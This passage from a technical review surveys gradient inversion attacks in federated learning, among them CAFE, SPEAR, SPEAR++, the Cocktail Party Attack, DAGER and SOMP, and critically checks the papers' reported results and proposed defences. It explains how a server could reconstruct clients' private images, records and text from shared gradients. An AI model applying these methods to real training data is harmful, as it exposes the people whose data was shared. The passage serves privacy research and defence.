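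The appendix also gives a bound on the error that remains if the attacker stops early, but the bound doesn't hold in general because it leaves out the cross terms between examples. Suppose the three estimates are off by 1, −1 and 0, so that the pair sums are off by 0, 1 and −1. The bound then implies that the squared errors of the estimates add up to at most about 1.5, but their sum is 2. The convergence theorem doesn't depend on this bound.

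### Step two: recovering the internal representations

The next target is each example's internal representation hₙ, the input to the first fully connected layer. The layer's weight gradient averages the products of inputs and sensitivities over the batch, and the server now knows the sensitivities, so the only unknowns left are the inputs. CAFE looks for the guesses ĥₙ that minimise

‖Σₙ sₙ ĥₙ vₙᵀ − ∇W‖²

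where vₙ is the row of recovered sensitivities for example n, and ∇W is the layer's weight gradient. In the earlier example of two mixed inputs, the attacker had three numbers and six unknowns. Here the bias gradients have already supplied the sensitivities, and later rounds mix the same inputs in new combinations.

The second theorem states that if N is less than m and V has rank N, this objective is also strongly convex and the guesses converge to the true representations. Rank N means that no example's list of sensitivities is a weighted sum of the other examples' lists. The theorem again requires the weights to stay fixed, and it assumes the sensitivities from step one are exact.

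Jin and colleagues met the first condition by using 800 images and a layer of m = 1,024 neurons. Many practical models wouldn't meet it. For example, in *UIFV*, a later study of vertical learning, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models with 300 first-layer neurons on about 33,000 bank records. But the conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, so failing them puts a model outside the theorem without making it safe.

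If the network has only fully connected layers, the input to the first one is the data itself, and the attack can stop here. The CAFE paper says the same of logistic regression, but the theorem rarely applies there. A logistic regression has at most one output per class, so N would have to be smaller than the number of classes.

### Step three: recovering the images

If convolutional layers come first, the attacker still has to get from each representation to an image. CAFE starts with random images and labels for all N examples and adjusts them to minimise

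α · ‖∇L(true batch) − ∇L(guessed batch)‖² + β · TV(x̂) + γ · Σₙ sₙ ‖ĥₙ − h(x̂ₙ)‖²

The first term is ordinary gradient matching with the squared Euclidean distance. The second is total variation, which CAFE sets to zero once an image is smooth enough, to avoid excessive blurring. The third aligns h(x̂ₙ), the representation that the guessed image produces in the known network, with the one recovered in step two. The numbers α, β and γ set the weight of each term.

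The third term handles each image separately. For example, the guess for image 17 has to reproduce that image's representation, whatever else was in the batch. This avoids much of the difficulty from the previous section, including the many possible orderings and the similar gradients of images with the same label.

Neither theorem covers this last step. Jin and colleagues list a theoretical guarantee for all three steps among their contributions, but their proofs go only as far as recovering the representations. Convolutional layers are non-linear and can discard detail, so two different images may have the same representation. The search can also get stuck before it finds a good match. The quality of the recovered images therefore has to be tested by experiment.

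### The tests with fixed weights

The researchers tested CAFE on CIFAR-10, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on Linnaeus 5, a set of photographs in five classes. Four simulated participants each held part of every image. The table gives PSNR in decibels for 800 images and fixed weights. The researchers stopped at B = 100 because of the limits of their graphics cards.

| Dataset | B = 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 100 |
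|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 30.83 | 35.70 | 31.83 | 36.87 | 38.94 |
| MNIST | 32.60 | 39.00 | 43.15 | 47.05 | 47.50 |
| Linnaeus 5 | 28.00 | 30.53 | 33.22 | 30.43 | 29.18 |

The reconstructions are very good. At 28 dB, the lowest score in the table, the typical pixel is off by about 4% of the full range. On small photographs of faces, CAFE scored above 42 dB. With 16 participants instead of four, the scores at B = 40 fell by 3 to 4 dB on CIFAR-10 and MNIST and rose by almost 7 dB on Linnaeus 5.

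Jin and colleagues conclude that a larger batch has almost no influence on the attack. That conclusion depends on how they counted. Every batch size in the table got the same number of rounds for a given dataset, so each image came up ten times as often at B = 100 as at B = 10. In the appendix, they instead held constant the number of epochs, or passes through the whole dataset. This gave the following PSNR scores on Linnaeus 5:

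| Epochs | B = 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.30 | 14.76 | 15.33 | 11.84 | 11.79 |
| 200 | 17.63 | 19.38 | 17.20 | 16.24 | 14.46 |
| 350 | 24.86 | 25.86 | 22.62 | 21.05 | 18.90 |

After 350 epochs, the score at B = 100 is 6 dB lower than at B = 10. This is consistent with the equation count, since 350 epochs amount to 28,000 rounds at B = 10 but only 2,800 at B = 100. Larger batches therefore slow CAFE down for a given number of epochs, but the scores were still rising at every batch size when the test ended.

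The paper also compares CAFE with earlier attacks at B = 40, including those of Zhu and colleagues and Geiping and colleagues, and SAPAG, a 2020 attack that measures the distance between gradients with a Gaussian kernel. The last two rows give results with GradInversion's penalties on batch statistics and on images that deviate from the consensus.

| Objective | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Linnaeus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
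| CAFE | 31.83 | 43.15 | 33.22 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 9.29 | 7.96 | 7.14 |
| Geiping and colleagues | 7.38 | 7.84 | 8.31 |
| SAPAG | 6.07 | 3.86 | 6.74 |
| GradInversion, statistics penalty | 18.94 | 13.38 | 8.09 |
| GradInversion, consensus penalty | 13.63 | 9.24 | 12.32 |

According to the paper's text, every rival score is below 10 dB, but four of the fifteen are higher, up to 18.94 dB. CAFE still leads by at least 12 dB on every dataset. This lead is over the rivals' objectives rather than their complete attacks, because the researchers substituted each objective into CAFE's own last step. They also tested GradInversion's two penalties separately, and GradInversion assumes that no label repeats, which is impossible with 40 images from five or ten classes.

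### Which part of the attack matters most?

The researchers removed one term at a time from the final objective, again at B = 40.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Linnaeus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CAFE | 31.83 | 43.15 | 33.22 |
| Without gradient matching | 33.93 | 31.93 | 28.62 |
| Without total variation | 18.25 | 31.98 | 23.22 |
| Without representation matching | 12.51 | 6.34 | 12.37 |

Removing the representation term from CAFE cuts its score from 31.83 to 12.51 dB on CIFAR-10 and by almost 37 dB on MNIST. Gradient matching matters much less, and on CIFAR-10 the attack does slightly better without it. Most of CAFE's success therefore comes from the algebra in its first two steps, although the literature usually groups it with the gradient-matching attacks.

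In the version of the attack in the last row, the attacker still knows which images are in each batch, and the guesses still have to fit the gradients of many overlapping batches. Those constraints rule out many false solutions in principle, as in the three-image example, but the search still fails. Knowing the indices seems to help mainly because it lets the attacker recover the representations, which make the search for each image much easier.

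### Attacking a model while it trains

At B = 40, the faster version of CAFE took 7,300 rounds to reach 27 dB on CIFAR-10, which is 365 passes through the 800 images with the weights unchanged. A server that followed the training protocol would update the model after every round, so it's hard to call the server in these tests purely passive. Jin and colleagues describe unchanged weights as the strongest setting for the attack.

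They also ran CAFE while the model was training. Recovery was worse at higher learning rates, meaning larger training steps. When the rate rose from 0.0001 to 0.001, PSNR fell from 31.24 to 25.22 dB on CIFAR-10 and from 31.82 to 23.60 dB on MNIST. On Linnaeus 5, PSNR fell at lower rates, from 30.74 dB at 0.000001 to 20.68 dB at 0.0001. They suggest that a higher learning rate could serve as a defence.

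These scores don't show how well the model was learning in the meantime. One further test did, on MNIST with a learning rate of 0.000001:

| Rounds | PSNR (dB) | Training loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.07 | 2.36 | 11% |
| 2,000 | 11.68 | 2.31 | 27% |
| 6,000 | 18.07 | 1.99 | 54% |
| 10,000 | 18.12 | 1.82 | 64% |
| 15,000 | 16.86 | 1.63 | 65% |
| 20,000 | 20.72 | 1.68 | 68% |

The paper presents this as a successful attack on a converging model, which overstates the result. After 20,000 rounds, or 1,000 passes through the data, the classifier still gets about a third of the digits wrong. A loss of 1.68 corresponds to a probability of about 19% for the correct digit, compared with 10% for random guessing. The attack's best score is also less than half the 43.15 dB it reached with fixed weights.

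So CAFE can extract a fair amount of data from a model that changes very slowly, but these tests provide little evidence about models that train at a normal speed. A well-trained model is also harder to attack, because its sensitivities are close to zero, which leaves little information for step two to use.

### Fake gradients

Jin and colleagues propose a defence in which participants upload altered gradients. Each participant generates a pool of random gradients and sorts the entries of each by size, along with those of its true gradient. It then picks the random gradient closest to the true one and rearranges its values to follow the true gradient's order. Large entries keep their positions, so the upload still moves the model in roughly the right direction, but it no longer contains the exact sums that CAFE relies on. On CIFAR-10 with fixed weights, the defence lowered the attack's PSNR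 from 28.68 to 7.67 dB.

The researchers write that fake gradients don't harm training, but their figures suggest some harm. After 8,000 rounds the training loss was 1.15 with fake gradients and 0.46 with true ones, and at every checkpoint from round 1,000 onwards it was roughly two to three times as high with fake gradients. Differential privacy did far worse, with a loss of 2.69 after 8,000 rounds. But that loss was the same at four privacy levels that differ by up to a factor of 100, so the noise was probably too strong for effective training at all of them. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the effect of milder noise.

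Fake gradients also have no formal privacy guarantee, as the paper acknowledges, and the reported test used the standard attack rather than one adapted to the defence. This matters because *CausShield* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that perturbation defences become much weaker against attackers with enough prior knowledge.

### Do vertical protocols expose what CAFE needs?

CAFE's biggest assumption is that the server sees the whole model and its gradients. *Vertical Federated Learning: Concepts, Advances and Challenges* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) describes a different arrangement as standard. Each participant keeps its own local model private. For each batch, it runs its features through this model and sends the outputs to the active party, the participant that holds the labels and usually coordinates the training. The active party combines the outputs, computes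 the loss and sends each participant the derivative of the loss with respect to that participant's outputs. Each participant then computes its own weight gradients and updates its model.

Under this protocol, the active party never receives the other participants' weights or weight gradients. This rules out CAFE as published, because its third step needs the weights of the layers that process the image. However, the active party does receive a separate, unaveraged output for every example. An attacker in that position already has the per-example representations that CAFE's first two steps recover from aggregated gradients, but lacks the local model that produced them.

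Yu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning*, consider vertical learning generally more vulnerable than horizontal learning, partly for this reason. Participants send such outputs at every training step and for every prediction, and an insider can match each output to a particular record because the records are aligned.

The alignment is hard to avoid. Participants usually find their common records with private set intersection, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the identifiers they share. The survey describes stricter methods, including one that aligns the union of two datasets and fills the gaps with synthetic records, so that neither side learns which people they have in common. These methods wouldn't stop CAFE by themselves, because it needs only consistent record numbers.

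Exact alignment may be less common than researchers assume. Wu, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice*, repeatedly sampled 1,000 databases from a public collection built from Wikidata and looked for pairs that might train together. Only 0.2% of potential pairs had fully matching records, and another 3.5% matched in part. The tables are encyclopaedic and average 118 rows, so they are weak evidence about a bank and a shop that can both identify customers by phone number. Partial overlap doesn't protect the overlapping records, since participants can still train on them.

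Encryption is a more direct obstacle. Yu and colleagues sort cryptographic protocols into three levels. The weakest hides the intermediate outputs but may still let a participant read the aggregated gradients of its own local model. The middle level reveals only the participant's finished local model, and the strongest hides that too. CAFE needs readable gradients from many rounds, so either of the two stronger levels would block it.

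This protection depends on who holds the decryption keys. *Practical Privacy Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning*, a 2020 study of widely used protocols, found that a participant colluding with the coordinator could steal all of the training data in a secure version of logistic regression. The attacker decrypts the gradients and solves a system of linear equations for the other party's features. The attack requires the coordinator's private key, which Yu and colleagues call a strong assumption.

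Without such help, linear algebra has limits even for simple models. The survey describes work by Hu and colleagues on logistic regression between two parties. If the other party has only one feature, the active party can work out the ratios between that feature's values when the batch is smaller than the number of features the active party holds. Hu and colleagues proved a hardness result for cases where the other party has two or more features.

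### Later attacks on vertical learning

*Images in Motion?*, a 2025 paper on video leakage, describes the known indices as side-channel information that can drastically improve reconstruction, even for very large batches, and this description fits CAFE. Much of the later work on vertical learning, however, starts from the outputs that participants send for each record instead of aggregated gradients.

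Yang, Chen and colleagues made this change deliberately, because attackers in vertical learning have limited access to gradients and participants rarely share their models. Their attack, UIFV, trains a second network to turn a participant's outputs back into the original features. It works on one record at a time, so averaging over a large batch offers no protection. Depending on the version, the attacker instead needs similar data from another source, the ability to query the victim's model, both, or a small number of the victim's real records.

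The researchers tested UIFV on three sets of financial and census records and on CIFAR-10, with the features divided between two parties. For comparison, they ran the 2019 attack by Zhu and colleagues at a batch size of 64, which recovered 13.63% of the values in the bank marketing data, 33.20% in the income data and 16.88% in the credit data. A categorical value counted as recovered if it was exactly right, and a number if it was within 0.2 of the true value on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers report that UIFV was significantly more accurate than existing methods. Their overview of seven earlier attacks leaves out CAFE, so it's unclear from the paper how UIFV compares with it.

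Jiang and colleagues describe a similar development across the field. The earliest attacks on these outputs needed real samples and repeated queries to the victim's model, but some later ones need much less. UnSplit, for example, assumes only that the attacker knows the structure of the local model. Reconstructions tend to be poor when that model has many layers or when the attacker's data differs from the victim's, although two recent attacks, SDAR and URVFL, have done better.

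*BVFLMSP* (2026), a paper on predicting patient survival, tests an attack modelled on CAFE, by Jin and colleagues, and also assumes an honest-but-curious server. But its attacker trains a decoder on the representations that participants send, and doesn't have to separate an aggregated gradient.

Repeated observations of the same records can still help an attacker in this setting. *PRIVEE* (2025) proposes a defence that perturbs what the attacker sees, and simulates an attacker who sends the same query many times. The reconstruction error fell roughly in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of queries. Stronger perturbation increased the error for any given number of queries, but did not stop it from shrinking towards zero.

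## Can a passive server separate a large batch without knowing the indices?

CAFE needs thousands of gradients and a list of which examples produced each one. In horizontal federated learning, a passive server usually has neither. Several published attacks can still separate the examples in a single gradient, and some recover them exactly. Most of the exact ones are analytic attacks, which use exact algebraic relations between a layer's gradients and its inputs. Each works only if some particular structure remains after the gradients are averaged.

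### Isolated examples

An example that gives a ReLU neuron a negative z adds nothing to that neuron's gradient. In the earlier worked example, the inputs (2, 5) and (4, 1) both activated the same neuron, so the ratio of the summed gradients was the blend (2.5, 4.0). If another neuron has a positive z for the first input and a negative z for the second, only the first input contributes to its gradient, and the ratio is exactly (2, 5). The first input is an isolated example, meaning the only one in its batch to activate a particular neuron.

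The server needs only one such neuron per example, but one would rarely arise by chance. If every neuron fired for each example independently with probability one half, a given neuron would fire for exactly one example in a batch of B with probability B/2^B. That is about 1% at B = 10 and, as Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi calculate, roughly 10⁻²⁸ at B = 100.

Real neurons fire much less evenly. The images in a batch share a large component, their average. A neuron with random weights fires for almost every example if its response to the average image is positive, and only for unusual examples if that response is negative. Neurons that rarely fire can isolate examples even in large batches, unless correlations between the weights cancel the response to the average.

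### The convex-hull bound

A neuron's weights and bias define a flat boundary in the space of inputs, with z positive on one side. The neuron can isolate an example only if this boundary separates it from all the others. For points on a sheet of paper, a straight line can cut off a single point only if that point is a corner of the shape a rubber band would make around them all. This shape is called the convex hull, and its corners are called vertices. The same condition applies in any number of dimensions.

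*Cutting Through Privacy* (Diana, Nusser and colleagues, 2025) uses this to bound how fast the expected number of recoverable examples can grow for B random inputs with d features each. The bound applies to every method that recovers only isolated examples, even if the server chooses the weights.

| How the inputs are distributed | Growth is at most of the order of |
|---|---|
| Uniformly in a ball | B^((d−1)/(d+1)) |
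| Uniformly in a cube | (log B)^(d−1) |
| Normally, with independent features | (log B)^((d−1)/2) |

For a fixed d, the recoverable share of the batch shrinks towards zero as B grows. If the examples have 10 features and lie in a ball, the first formula, ignoring constant factors, gives about 285 recoverable examples out of 1,000 (29%), but only about 81,000 out of a million (8%).

The bound matters mainly for tables with few columns. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072 and the exponent in the first formula is 0.9993, so the bound is barely a limit. If a batch has at most d + 1 examples and none is a blend of the others, every example is a vertex. A suitable set of neurons could therefore isolate all 128 images in a CIFAR-10 batch, and a random layer fails only because its boundaries fall in the wrong places. Diana and colleagues suggest that images may be harder to isolate than their pixel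 count implies, because they tend to lie near lower-dimensional surfaces. That depends on the shape of the surface, since points on a circle are all vertices even though a circle is one-dimensional.

### SPEAR: using the zeros without isolation

*SPEAR* (Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues, 2024) uses the ReLU zeros even when no neuron isolates an example. It was the first attack to recover whole batches of more than one example exactly from what a passive server receives.

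The attack starts from the low rank of the weight gradient. The gradient's rows, one per neuron, all lie in the B-dimensional space of possible blends described earlier, and the attacker has to find the real inputs in that space.

In a batch of three images, two neurons that are both inactive for image 3 give two different blends of images 1 and 2. Those blends determine the plane through the origin that contains images 1 and 2. In the same way, two neurons inactive for image 2 determine the plane that contains images 1 and 3. Image 1 lies on the line where the two planes meet, and the bias gradient determines how far along that line it is.

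The server doesn't know which neurons are inactive for which image, so SPEAR picks pairs of gradient rows at random and tests the planes they define. In an untrained network, about half of the neurons are inactive for any given image, so about half of the rows lie in a correct plane and far fewer lie in a wrong one. Once the attack has a full set of candidates, it can check the whole batch by feeding the recovered images through the layer. Each image must activate exactly the neurons for which its recovered sensitivities are non-zero.

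Larger batches require a set of B − 1 neurons, instead of a pair, that are all inactive for the same example. A random set meets this condition with a probability of about B/2^(B−1), or 1 in 2,048 at B = 16. Finding all 16 examples takes about 180,000 attempts on average. By the same formula, a batch of 100 would take about 3 × 10³⁰ attempts.

At B = 20, SPEAR recovered 99% of the batches in each of five tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and two sizes of ImageNet photograph, usually in two or three minutes. On ImageNet images of 256 by 256 pixels, its reconstructions scored 124.2 dB, an error of less than a millionth of the pixel range, compared with 19.6 dB for Geiping and colleagues' attack. It needed no labels and no assumptions about what images look like. But in a network 200 neurons wide, the success rate fell from 99% at B = 20 to 63% at B = 24, because more batches exceeded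 the limit of two billion attempts.

SPEAR also has conditions that more computing power can't remove:

- The attacked layer must be fully connected, with a ReLU directly after or before it. Activations that are rarely exactly zero don't supply the pattern that the attack needs.
- B can't exceed either the layer's width m or its number of inputs d.
- No example's input may be a weighted sum of the others' inputs, and the same goes for their lists of sensitivities. Two copies of one photograph break this condition.

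Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *No More Guessing* that tabular datasets rarely meet the condition on d, because a batch of customer records easily has more rows than columns. This isn't always an obstacle, since SPEAR recovered batches of 16 records from the Adult census data with every categorical value correct.

If convolutional layers come first, SPEAR recovers internal representations, and the attacker still has to search for the images. For ImageNet batches of 16 in a pre-trained VGG-16, the recovered representations had a cosine similarity of 0.984 with the true ones. The final images were still far from exact, with an LPIPS of 0.362, though this was better than the 0.562 from Geiping and colleagues' attack.

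The paper's most worrying result is theoretical. Under a simplified model of the zeros, Dimitrov and colleagues showed that an exhaustive search would very probably succeed for much larger batches, as long as B is well below m. The gradients of these batches still contain the examples, which are safe only because the search takes too much computation. Since a server can store gradients indefinitely, a faster method could expose examples from gradients that clients sent years earlier.

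The researchers also began developing a faster method. They used the blurry images from Geiping and colleagues' attack to guess which neurons were inactive for each example, then ran SPEAR on those neurons. This recovered all ten test batches at B = 50 and six of ten at B = 100. In the four failures, the method still found more than 97 of the 100 target directions.

### SPEAR++: a faster search

*SPEAR++* (Bakarsky, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) replaces the random guessing with optimisation. A correct plane contains an unusually large number of the gradient's rows. SPEAR++ starts from a random plane, or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and tilts it to reduce the sum of the rows' distances from it. Minimising this sum tends to make many of the distances exactly zero, as they are for a correct plane. The technique comes from sparse dictionary learning, which represents data as combinations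 of a few unknown components.

The researchers attacked untampered networks with three hidden layers on CIFAR-10 and counted a batch as recovered if its average PSNR was above 90 dB. Each entry below covers 100 batches.

| Width m | Smaller batch | Medium batch | Larger batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | B = 20: 95% | B = 25: 77% | B = 30: 25% |
| 1,000 | B = 65: 100% | B = 100: 41% | B = 150: 0% |
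| 4,000 | B = 100: 100% | B = 150: 100% | B = 210: 7% |

A simpler optimiser raised the success rate at B = 210 to 77% but did no better in any other setting. Bakarsky and colleagues expect the main version to catch up if it gets more than the one million random starts used per run.

The tenfold increase in batch size over SPEAR thus comes partly from a much wider layer. At every width, recovery fails above a certain batch size, and this limit grows slightly more slowly than the width. When B is large relative to m, the search also settles more often on planes that match no example. The other conditions are the same as for SPEAR, including the limits that m and d place on B.

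### Recover, check and subtract

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi returned to isolated examples and found a way to exceed the convex-hull bound. Suppose one neuron fires only for image 1, a second for images 1 and 2, and a third for images 2 and 3. At first, only image 1 is isolated. After recovering image 1, the server can compute its contribution to every neuron's gradient and subtract it, which leaves image 2 alone at the second neuron. Recovering and subtracting image 2 then leaves image 3 alone at the third.

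Geometrically, the attack removes the outer points of the cloud, so points that were inside become vertices. The convex-hull bound doesn't apply because it covers only the examples that are isolated at the start. The procedure resembles decoding a Luby transform code, which rebuilds a message with missing parts by first solving the pieces with one unknown, then substituting the results into the rest.

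The ratio at each neuron gives a candidate image, but most early candidates are blends, and subtracting one would corrupt everything recovered afterwards. The server therefore runs each candidate through its own copy of the network and computes the sensitivities it would have with each possible label. For a real example, the correct label reproduces the observed bias gradient at the neurons that isolate it, while no label does so for a blend. The check also gives the server the label it needs for the subtraction, without any outside data.

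The attack stalls when every remaining active neuron fires for at least two unrecovered examples. It works only on networks that begin with a fully connected layer followed by a ReLU, which excludes ordinary image classifiers that begin with convolutions. All the tests used 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps rounding errors small over repeated subtractions, while federated training normally uses 32 bits or fewer.

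In the main passive test, on a two-layer network with 1,000 hidden neurons, the attack recovered 99.7% of the images in ImageNet batches of 64 and 94.7% in batches of 128. The abstract gives this range as 94–100% and calls the network "honestly trained". The server hadn't tampered with the network, but its weights were still at their random initial values, so the result doesn't show what the attack would recover later in training.

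Results on the other datasets vary enormously. The table gives the average share of examples recovered by a passive server.

| Dataset | B = 64 | B = 128 | B = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.9% | 88.1% | 26.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 100% | 72.2% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| HARUS (phone sensor records) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
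| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 67.2% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| MNIST | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The paper's introduction reports near-complete recovery on image benchmarks up to B = 128, but at that size only ImageNet and CIFAR-100 reach 94%.

Recovery also drops sharply between batches of 128 and 256 examples on several datasets, because each subtraction has to expose enough new examples for the attack to continue. In one run with 256 examples and 1,024 neurons, the attack recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 examples in successive rounds, then stalled at 61. The examples it recovered first were unusual, such as photographs much darker than the rest. An average recovery rate therefore understates the risk to people whose data is atypical.

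It's hard to say whether this attack beats SPEAR++. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi write that SPEAR++ handles at most about 65 examples at a width of 1,000 and fails at 150, but this omits the 41% of batches that SPEAR++ recovered at B = 100. The two papers also measure success differently: the SPEAR++ paper counts a batch as recovered only if its images are almost perfect on average, while the newer paper counts each recovered example. On CIFAR-10, both attacks recover nearly everything at around B = 64 and much less at somewhat larger sizes.

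### The Cocktail Party Attack: gradients as mixed signals

The exact attacks so far all depend on ReLU zeros. *Cocktail Party Attack* (Kariyappa, Guo and colleagues, 2022) instead uses blind source separation, a method from signal processing. If several people talk at once in a room with several microphones, each microphone records a different mixture of their voices. Blind source separation recovers the voices without knowing how loud each one was at each microphone. In a fully connected layer, the neurons' weight gradients correspond to the recordings, the B inputs to the voices, and the sensitivities to the unknown volumes.

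The attack separates the images with independent component analysis, which assumes that the sources are statistically independent and not normally distributed. Independence means that knowing one image's pixel values gives no information about another's. Mixing independent signals generally brings the result closer to a normal distribution, so the method searches for combinations of the recordings whose values are as far from normal as possible, and which differ from one another. Real images are only approximately independent. For example, several portraits with the same framing are related. When the independence assumption fails, the separated images can still contain traces of each other.

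The attack doesn't need labels or a particular activation function. For convolutional networks, it recovers the representations that enter a fully connected layer and then searches for images that produce them. Dimitrov et al. and Diana et al. (2025) both class it as a passive-server attack, and the abstract of the paper that introduced it describes no change to the model.

Kariyappa and colleagues report that the attack approximately recovers images from batches of up to 1,024, far more than any exact passive attack has managed. Diana and colleagues (2025) describe the published images as very noisy for batches above about 200. Their 2026 paper adds that the quality of attacks of this general kind falls sharply on ImageNet beyond 256 images. The 1,024 figure is therefore not comparable with SPEAR++'s 210, where people can't tell successful reconstructions from the originals.

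Approximate recovery also leaves the attacker unsure which results are accurate. A person can usually pick out the good results when the data are photographs, but a wrong financial or medical record can look as plausible as a right one. The 2026 paper argues that even an attack that recovers 10% of the records is a serious threat, but a much smaller one if the attacker can't tell which 10% are correct.

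### Restricting the search to the space of blends

Bouros and Liavas combine this linear structure with gradient matching. In the two-input example, the inputs (2, 5) and (4, 1) and the blend (2.5, 4.0) lie on one line. Ratios from two neurons determine that line, so the attacker can search along it instead of across the whole plane. For a batch of B inputs, the line becomes a space of B − 1 dimensions, which the affine version of their attack searches. The linear version searches the slightly larger space that also passes through the origin, and doesn't need the ratios.

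Each constraint has a soft form and a hard form. The soft form, which produced the results reported earlier, penalises guesses outside the space. The hard form allows only guesses inside it. For 128 CIFAR-10 images, the hard linear form reduces the number of unknowns from 393,216 pixel values to 16,384 coefficients. The attack still relies on gradient matching to choose among the remaining points.

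Unlike the tests of the recover-and-subtract attack, these experiments used trained networks. They also compared the method with the Cocktail Party Attack, though on only five batches per setting. On Tiny-ImageNet with LeakyReLU activations and B = 128, the soft affine version did better, with an LPIPS of 0.092 compared with 0.274 for the Cocktail Party Attack. With ordinary ReLU it did worse, with 0.664 compared with 0.275. The second layer of the ReLU network had at most ten active neurons, too few to determine a space for more than about ten examples. This didn't affect the Cocktail Party Attack because it uses only one layer.

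The results for a pre-trained VGG-16 depended mostly on labels. The table gives the cosine similarity between the recovered and true representations of ImageNet images.

| Attack | B = 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocktail Party Attack | 0.948 | 0.921 | 0.922 | 0.933 | 0.919 |
| Hard affine, labels unknown | 0.964 | 0.888 | 0.792 | 0.678 | 0.622 |
| Hard linear, labels unknown | 0.922 | 0.863 | 0.791 | 0.676 | 0.614 |
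| Hard linear, labels known | 0.998 | 0.992 | 0.991 | 0.982 | 0.957 |

Without labels, the Cocktail Party Attack was better than the subspace attacks at every batch size except 16, and its quality barely declined as the batch grew. Its assumption suits these representations because they have thousands of dimensions and tend to be weakly correlated across images. Overestimating the batch size improved the subspace attacks, but the Cocktail Party Attack was still better from B = 64 upwards.

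At small batch sizes, the subspace methods often produced clearer images than the Cocktail Party Attack, but they sometimes returned the same image twice and recovered fewer distinct images.

### Text: a limited set of possible inputs

Text gives the attacker an advantage over images because the server can test every possible token, which it couldn't do with every possible image. A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers from a table that the server also has, and there are usually tens or hundreds of thousands of possible tokens.

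The test again uses low rank. In a transformer, the first attention layer multiplies the embeddings by weight matrices, and the gradient of each matrix lies in the space spanned by the embeddings of the tokens in the batch. If the batch has far fewer tokens than the embedding has dimensions, this space is a small part of the full embedding space, and the embedding of a token that isn't in the batch will almost certainly lie outside it. Finding a token's embedding inside the space is therefore strong evidence that the token is in the batch.

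The server still has to arrange the tokens into sentences. DAGER, a 2024 attack by Petrov and colleagues, extended the test to the next layer, where each token's representation also depends on the text before it. This let DAGER reject wrong sequences and recover whole batches exactly under suitable conditions. Long texts, however, soon exceed the token limit described earlier. Sixteen film reviews of up to 512 tokens each can contain 8,192 tokens, twice the 4,096 dimensions of the language model GPT-J-6B. The exhaustive search also becomes slow for long texts.

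*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) replaced the strict test with a ranking. Its attack, also for a passive server, first shortlists tokens by how well they fit the gradients of the separate attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer. It then builds candidate sentences from the shortlist, favouring fluent ones. Finally, it computes each candidate's gradient and looks for a small set of at most B gradients whose weighted sum best matches the observed gradient. Removing this last step reduced quality the most, especially in larger batches.

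The table compares the two attacks on GPT-J-6B. The scores measure overlap with the original text, and 100 is a perfect match. Li and Li ran both attacks themselves.

| Text | Attack | B = 4 | B = 8 | B = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (long film reviews) | DAGER | 58.4 | 39.2 | 31.6 |
| IMDB | SOMP | 89.3 | 73.5 | 76.4 |
| CoLA (short sentences) | DAGER | 92.9 | 87.8 | 84.8 |
| CoLA | SOMP | 96.3 | 94.5 | 89.7 |
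| SST-2 (short review excerpts) | DAGER | 100.0 | 92.9 | 87.1 |
| SST-2 | SOMP | 100.0 | 95.8 | 92.6 |

SOMP's advantage over DAGER is large for long reviews and small for short sentences, where DAGER already does well. DAGER recovers a single long review almost perfectly but fails when several long texts share one gradient.

It's unclear which measure the scores use. Li and Li label them ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts have in common. But both attacks' scores for IMDB and CoLA at B = 4 and 8 are identical to the ROUGE-2 scores in the paper's appendix, which count shared pairs of neighbouring words. The comparison between the attacks holds under either measure.

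Li and Li report that SOMP still recovers meaningful text from IMDB reviews at B = 128, but they show the scores only in a graph. High overlap with the original text doesn't guarantee the right meaning. In one batch of four, SOMP reproduced a reviewer's sentence about the films of Lars von Trier almost perfectly, but changed "indifferent" to "different".

### The methods compared

The batch sizes below are the largest with notable published results for a passive server. The studies used different networks and measures of success.

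| Method | Required layer | Data tested | Batch size | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPEAR | Fully connected, next to a ReLU | Images, census records | About 25; 100 with help from gradient matching | Exact |
| SPEAR++ | Fully connected, followed by a ReLU | Images | 210 at width 4,000 (77% of batches) | Exact |
| Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi | Fully connected first layer with a ReLU | Images, sensor records | 128 (94.7% of ImageNet images, untrained network) | Exact for the examples it reaches |
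| Cocktail Party Attack | Fully connected | Images | 1,024, very noisy above about 200 | Approximate |
| Bouros and Liavas | One or more fully connected layers | Images | 128 to 256, depending on activation and labels | Approximate |
| DAGER | Self-attention | Text | 16 short texts with few errors; far fewer long ones | Exact if the batch has few enough tokens |
| SOMP | Self-attention | Text | 16; some meaningful text at 128 | Approximate |

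## How does model architecture change the risk?

In *How Does a Deep Learning Model Architecture Impact Its Privacy?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) ran the same gradient-matching attack on two trained image classifiers of similar size. The attack recovered small photographs with a mean PSNR of 36.24 dB from Swin-T, a transformer, but only 11.30 dB from ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Analytic attacks also depend on architecture, because each needs a particular kind of layer. But a feature that helps an analytic attack may not help gradient matching, and may even hinder it.

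### Fully connected layers, convolution and pooling

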